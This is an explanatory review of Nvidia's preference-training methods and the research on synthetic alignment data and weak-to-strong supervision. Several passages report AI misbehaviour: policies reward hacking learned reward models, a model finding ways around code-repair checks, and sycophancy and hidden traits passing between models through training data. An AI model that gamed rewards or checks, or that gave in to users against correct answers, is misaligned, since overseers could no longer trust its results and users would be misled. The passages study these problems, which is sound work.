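
In February 2025, Nvidia published the kind of comparison missing from the 2024 results. Sun and colleagues compared training methods to find which best satisfied a given judge. Human judges would have been expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward as the truth.

The team fine-tuned the 8B and 70B base versions of Llama 3 on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. Each fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to each of 120,000 real user prompts from the LMSYS collection. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random other response became the rejected one. After preference training, the team measured how often the judge scored the preference-trained model's response above the fine-tuned model's on 1,024 unseen LMSYS prompts and 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The 8B results are averages of three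 runs, while the 70B results come from one.

| Method (win rate, %) | 8B, LMSYS | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, LMSYS | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Offline RPO | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Online RPO | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Online RPO, learned reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |

Nvidia trained offline in 2024, meaning on a fixed set of responses. With careful tuning, offline DPO and RPO were about equal, with DPO slightly ahead in three of the four columns. This is the best evidence against crediting the RPO loss for the 2024 gains, but it has three limits. The team saved the model regularly during training and kept the version with the best validation reward, which would hide overfitting in a long DPO run. They measured only the judge's reward, which would not show the trade-offs between benchmarks that Nvidia had seen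 with DPO. They tried values of η from 1 to 100 for RPO, and at the upper end the target gaps become so large that RPO behaves almost like DPO, which may help explain the close result.

Online training made a larger difference. The model writes new responses throughout training and the judge scores them immediately, so the model learns from its current behaviour. Online RPO used four responses per prompt instead of two, although that change made no clear difference offline. Online RPO also beat RLOO, an established reinforcement-learning method, by 85.7% to 78.5% on the LMSYS prompts at 70B, and some of the RLOO runs crashed.

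Repeated rounds of training helped both online and offline. Over three rounds of offline RPO with new responses each time, the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 79.3% to 88.1% and then 92.2%. Online, it rose from 85.5% to 93.8%. Three rounds of DPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 68.6% to 84.5%, so repetition improved results far more than the choice between DPO and RPO did. The later rounds also used new prompts, which may account for some of the gain.

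The team also used DPO on the 8B model to compare real LMSYS prompts with synthetic ones. Real prompts gave a higher win rate on the LMSYS test (70.5% against 67.3%), but synthetic prompts did slightly better on AlpacaEval (73.3% against 71.6%). For training prompts, similarity to the test prompts seems to matter more than human authorship.

For the last row of the table, the team pretended that the judge was unavailable during training, so they trained a new reward model on the preference pairs and used it for online RPO. The new model's scores kept rising during training while the judge's scores fell. The policy had learned to exploit the new model's errors, a problem known as reward hacking, and it ended up barely better than before preference training. A policy could also exploit errors in Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but this wouldn't show up in the study, which treats that model's scores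 as correct. A 93.8% win rate therefore does not mean that people would prefer the responses 93.8% of the time.

An outside comparison was less favourable to RPO. Viano and colleagues tested several methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using two benchmarks. RPO came first in only one of the six tests, and they found it hard to tune. They were promoting their own methods, one of which won three tests. Their formula for RPO also reverses the order of the two distributions in Nvidia's KL divergence. If their code does the same, they tested a different loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when a is far from zero. This could explain the tuning problems.

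### Where Nvidia used RPO next, and what replaced it

Nvidia continued to use RPO in 2025. It trained the 8B chat model in *Nemotron-H* (2025) with RPO on general prompts, then on prompts like those in IFEval, and finally on pairs the model had just generated. It increased the reward scale in the last stage because this improved test scores, although it also makes RPO more like DPO. Before that, Nvidia had compared repeated offline RPO with repeated DPO on two experimental 8B models and found only marginal differences. RPO produced the best version of one model, and DPO produced the best version of the other.

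Nvidia then used online RPO for the 49-billion-parameter Super model in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of reasoning models. Two rounds raised the model's Arena Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1 and improved its scores on every other test except IFEval. For the smaller Nano model, Nvidia used the second of two offline RPO rounds to improve instruction following, and IFEval rose from 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning on. IFEval improved when the training prompts targeted instruction following but not when they covered general chat, which suggests that the data also contributed to the 2024 jump.

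For Ultra, the largest Llama-Nemotron model, Nvidia replaced RPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. According to the *llama 3 3 nemotron super 49b v1 5* model card, Nvidia still used RPO for chat in a later version of Super, along with DPO for tool use and reinforcement learning for reasoning. By August 2025, Nvidia was using GRPO for chat as well, while keeping DPO for tool use, as *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes. The change from RPO to GRPO is smaller than it may seem, because online RPO already trains on new responses and their scores. Sun and colleagues showed that one version of online RPO is mathematically the same as RLOO, another reinforcement-learning method.

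Nvidia used much more reinforcement learning in the Nemotron 3 generation. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once, then a stage based on human feedback. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia reports that training on all these tasks together was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. This is nearly the opposite of its 2024 finding, though that finding was about SFT rather than reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), software engineering and human feedback still each had their own stage.

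In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia combines rewards from automatic checks and reward models in one reinforcement-learning stage. For the Super model, it also trains separate specialist models, including an "alignment teacher" for chat. A reward model compares each of this teacher's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia then distills the specialists into Super. Super generates a response, the relevant specialist assigns a probability to each token, and training raises or lowers Super's probability for that token depending on whether the specialist's was higher or lower.

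## The weak-to-strong loop and the debate over synthetic alignment data

Nvidia had no chat version of Nemotron-4 340B to generate the first training data, so it started with Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and switched to its own models as they improved. Nvidia calls this iterative weak-to-strong alignment.

### How the loop ran

In the first round, Mixtral generated conversations and preference data, and Nvidia used them to align an unfinished checkpoint called 340B-Interm-1-Base. This checkpoint already outperformed Mixtral's base model, and the resulting chat model outperformed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. In the second round, the new chat model replaced Mixtral as the generator, and Nvidia used its output to align a later checkpoint, 340B-Interm-2-Base.

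The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* concludes that the teacher "does not impose a ceiling on the student model". It attributes the improvement both to stronger base models, which produce stronger chat models from the same data, and to better data, which produces stronger chat models from the same base model. Both explanations are plausible, but Nvidia gives no scores for the individual rounds and no test that separates the two effects. Such a test would require four training runs, pairing each checkpoint with each dataset. Nvidia also switched from a language-model judge to its reward model in later datasets, so some of the gain in data quality may have come from the change of judge.

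It isn't surprising that a student with a better base model beats its teacher, since most of a chat model's knowledge comes from pretraining. Mixtral's data may have mainly taught the 340B checkpoint how to answer requests. Nvidia's more interesting claim is that a better generator improves a fixed base model, but the company gives no numbers for it.

### What the loop shows about oversight

Nvidia took the idea from a safety experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models whose work they cannot reliably evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong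 model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it, and nearly 80% when an extra loss term reinforced its own confident predictions. When predicting which chatbot response people prefer, the task closest to Nvidia's work, students usually recovered only about 10%.

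Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one, much as in Nvidia's loop. This helped on chess puzzles, but in preliminary experiments it helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

The two projects mean different things by "weak". Nvidia calls a model weak if it scores lower on benchmarks than the next one, whatever its size. People could still judge Mixtral's answers, and Nvidia didn't train on them unchecked. It checked them against known answers or with programs where it could, and used a reward model trained on human ratings for much of the rest. Burns and colleagues left the supervisor's mistakes in because they were studying what happens when nobody can remove them. Nvidia also had no ceiling to compare with, such as the same checkpoint aligned on a large set of expert human data, so nobody can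 calculate how much of the gap its loop recovered.

Nvidia's loop therefore shows that a developer can align a better base model without first finding a better teacher, as long as people can recognise good answers. It provides very little evidence about how to supervise a model whose answers people can't check. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that even the OpenAI experiment is an imperfect guide to that problem. Their strong models had learned from human text that already contained good answers to the experiment's tasks, and a future model may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

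Later theory gives similar reasons for caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. But it also identifies the weak teacher's accuracy and calibration as a main limit, and warns that training the student too long makes it fit the teacher's errors.

Nvidia later encountered a practical version of the oversight problem. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than the policy. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but many failures remained. Nvidia responded by building a new reward model from Ultra itself, which strengthened the supervisor instead of relying on the student to generalise beyond a weak one.

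### Does training on model output only copy style?

The best-known case against imitation came a year before Nemotron-4 340B. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge and coding, and sometimes did worse, even when trained on more conversations. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

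The same study found two exceptions, and Nvidia's project fits both. First, imitation worked well on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual test brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Nvidia's 800,000 code examples were similarly targeted and raised the coding score well above the base model's. Second, Gudibande and colleagues found that a better base model helped far more than extra imitation data, and thought imitation could replace human annotation for a developer whose base model was already strong enough. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Nvidia's base model scored 81.1 with five worked examples in the prompt, and the final chat model scored 78.7 with none. The settings differ, but the scores show no sign that alignment added general knowledge.

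Gudibande and colleagues studied SFT, but preference training behaves differently. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it could write itself. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from weaker models. SFT on the better response in each pair lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

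Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used GPT-4o to rank responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters. They took every chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, without using a judge. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks for the 8-billion-parameter student, which scored 57.2 before preference training.

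| Preference data | Score of the model writing chosen responses | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The first row is the most striking, because the student improved by learning from a model that scored 11 points below it.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple classifier that labels each input 0 or 1. Suppose the two teachers have parameter vectors c and r, and the perfect classifier has t, all scaled to length 1. Training raises the probability of c's label and lowers that of r's. The two effects cancel wherever the teachers agree, so averaged over random inputs the student moves in the direction c − r. The part of this movement that points towards the perfect classifier is:

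(c − r) · t = c · t − r · t

This is positive whenever c is the more accurate teacher, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of c − r is noise, which could make the student worse. But when the student has many parameters, the noise is usually almost unrelated to its existing errors, so the student improves if training stops early enough.

These results also bear on Nvidia's claim that better generators give better data. In the same study, SFT kept improving as the generator got stronger, but preference training gained little once the chosen responses had reached the student's level. When the Allen Institute for AI built its open model *Olmo 3* (2025), it found that newer generators alone did not improve its preference data, and it had to increase the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. I think replacing Mixtral in Nvidia's loop probably helped the SFT stages more than DPO and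 RPO, though nobody has tested this.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends the result to reasoning, showing that pairs from two weak reasoning models improved a student about as much as pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), pairs from two sizes of a search model did not improve a stronger student.

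Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the most serious objection. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Suppose the first uses bullet points in a share p of its responses and the second in a share q. Someone who looked only at bullet points could then pick the chosen response with accuracy:

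½ + ½ |p − q|

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%, and collecting more pairs doesn't reduce it. A model trained with DPO can lower its loss by learning the habit instead of the quality. When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, its average score rose by 4.8 points. When the responses came from single pairs of generators, the score fell by 0.1 on average. Using more generators recovered part of the lost performance for most models, even without a judge.

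Their students and generators differed from those of Geng and colleagues, so both sets of results can be right. The Olmo 3 developers combined single-pair data with judged data and found that the gains were complementary. Nvidia's 2024 method avoided the fixed-pair problem because several models answered each prompt and any of them could supply the chosen response.

### Does repeated training on model output degrade models?

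In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next generation on its output, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well and lost information about rare content. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round.

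Replacing the old data is the main problem. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, analysed linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's output replaces the previous data, but it never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value if the data accumulates, because each new round makes up a smaller share of the total. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that filtering model output with a verifier can also prevent model collapse, even if the verifier makes some mistakes.

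Nvidia's loop had little in common with the set-up in which models collapsed. Each round started with a base model pretrained on a large corpus of real documents and code, and only the fine-tuning examples came from the previous chat model. Nvidia also included real user prompts and filtered the responses. A gradual loss of variety in the responses seems a more realistic risk than collapse, and most benchmarks would not reveal it.

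Filtering is easiest when a program can do the checking. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia had models write about 100,000 examples of code for its own processors. It rejected programs that failed to compile or gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest. A model can still find a way around such checks. When training on software repairs, Nvidia had to delete the later history of each code repository and block downloads so that the model could not look up the correct fix.

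### Do hidden traits and shared errors pass from model to model?

Filtering synthetic data removes only the problems that the filter can detect. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls and had it write number sequences. A second model trained on those sequences also came to favour owls, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model and generally disappeared when they did not. Mixtral and the 340B checkpoint had different bases, so the first round of Nvidia's loop probably carried little of this risk. In the second round, the teacher and student came from the same pretraining run, which is closer to the condition under which the effect appeared.

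*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) suggests that preference pairs can pass on a trait between models that don't share a base. The paper measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 factual questions and 11 forms of objection. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

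Most of the increase came from the single-pair data, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate.

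Almost nothing in the data looked suspicious. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and in the 11 where a user corrected a fact, the model did not abandon a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by a detection method made little difference. Six other preference methods had the same effect as DPO, though Blank and colleagues did not test RPO. SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half as large an increase.

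Using many generators and a judge reduced the problem, as it did for Curci and colleagues. Olmo 3's judged pairs caused less than half the increase that the full dataset did, and Tülu 3, trained only on judged pairs, became slightly less likely to give in after DPO. Nvidia's mix of generators and its reward model probably gave some similar protection. But a reward model trained on ratings of individual responses cannot directly detect a trait that is spread thinly over a whole dataset.

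Errors can also go unnoticed when the judge is related to the generator. Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that language-model judges favour student models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model derived from it, or from another model in its family. This is another reason to suspect that Nvidia's reward model favoured responses from related models. Such favouritism matters less for the published results, which came from GPT-4 judges, human annotators and tests with checkable answers. Nvidia acknowledges a similar risk in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, where one Gemma model both translated pretraining documents into Indian languages and scored the translations.

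### Where Nvidia's alignment data has come from since 2024

Nvidia continued to pay for human annotation. Its 2025 dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, contains over 40,000 human-annotated comparisons, about four times as many as HelpSteer2, and covers science, coding and languages other than English. A reward model trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.5% for the 2024 reward model. Nvidia again added newly collected preference data for the alignment teacher of Nemotron 3.5 Super.

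The written examples now come largely from other companies' open models. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia took prompts from public conversation datasets, sampled several answers from the Chinese model GLM-5, and used its own reward model to select the best. It also used GLM-5 to generate the user's turns, with instructions to challenge assumptions or ask for clarification. This is close to the 2024 recipe, but with a strong outside model as the generator. Nvidia generated the mathematics solutions with DeepSeek models and the competitive programming solutions with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it used Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming.

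The loop itself survives in a different form. Nvidia trained more than ten specialist versions of Ultra, for areas such as software engineering, search and chat, and distilled them into the main model with the token-by-token method it later used for Nemotron 3.5 Super. After one round, Nvidia trained further specialists from the improved model and repeated the process. This time it published scores for each round:

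| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

A student model can outscore the specialist that teaches it, but Nvidia's did so on only two of the 11 tests the company lists, and by only half a point on one of them, MultiChallenge. The student learned least on Humanity's Last Exam, where it closed 17% of the gap with its specialist. Nvidia's explanation is that the reasoning specialist had trained on extra solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that the student rarely produced such reasoning for the specialist to score.

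Training on data generated by other models can also damage a model that already converses well. Nvidia built *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small model for voice assistants and game characters, from Google's Gemma 4. Supervised fine-tuning on data from various teacher models improved its tool use but made its conversation worse and its answers wordier, so Nvidia trained the released model with reinforcement learning alone.
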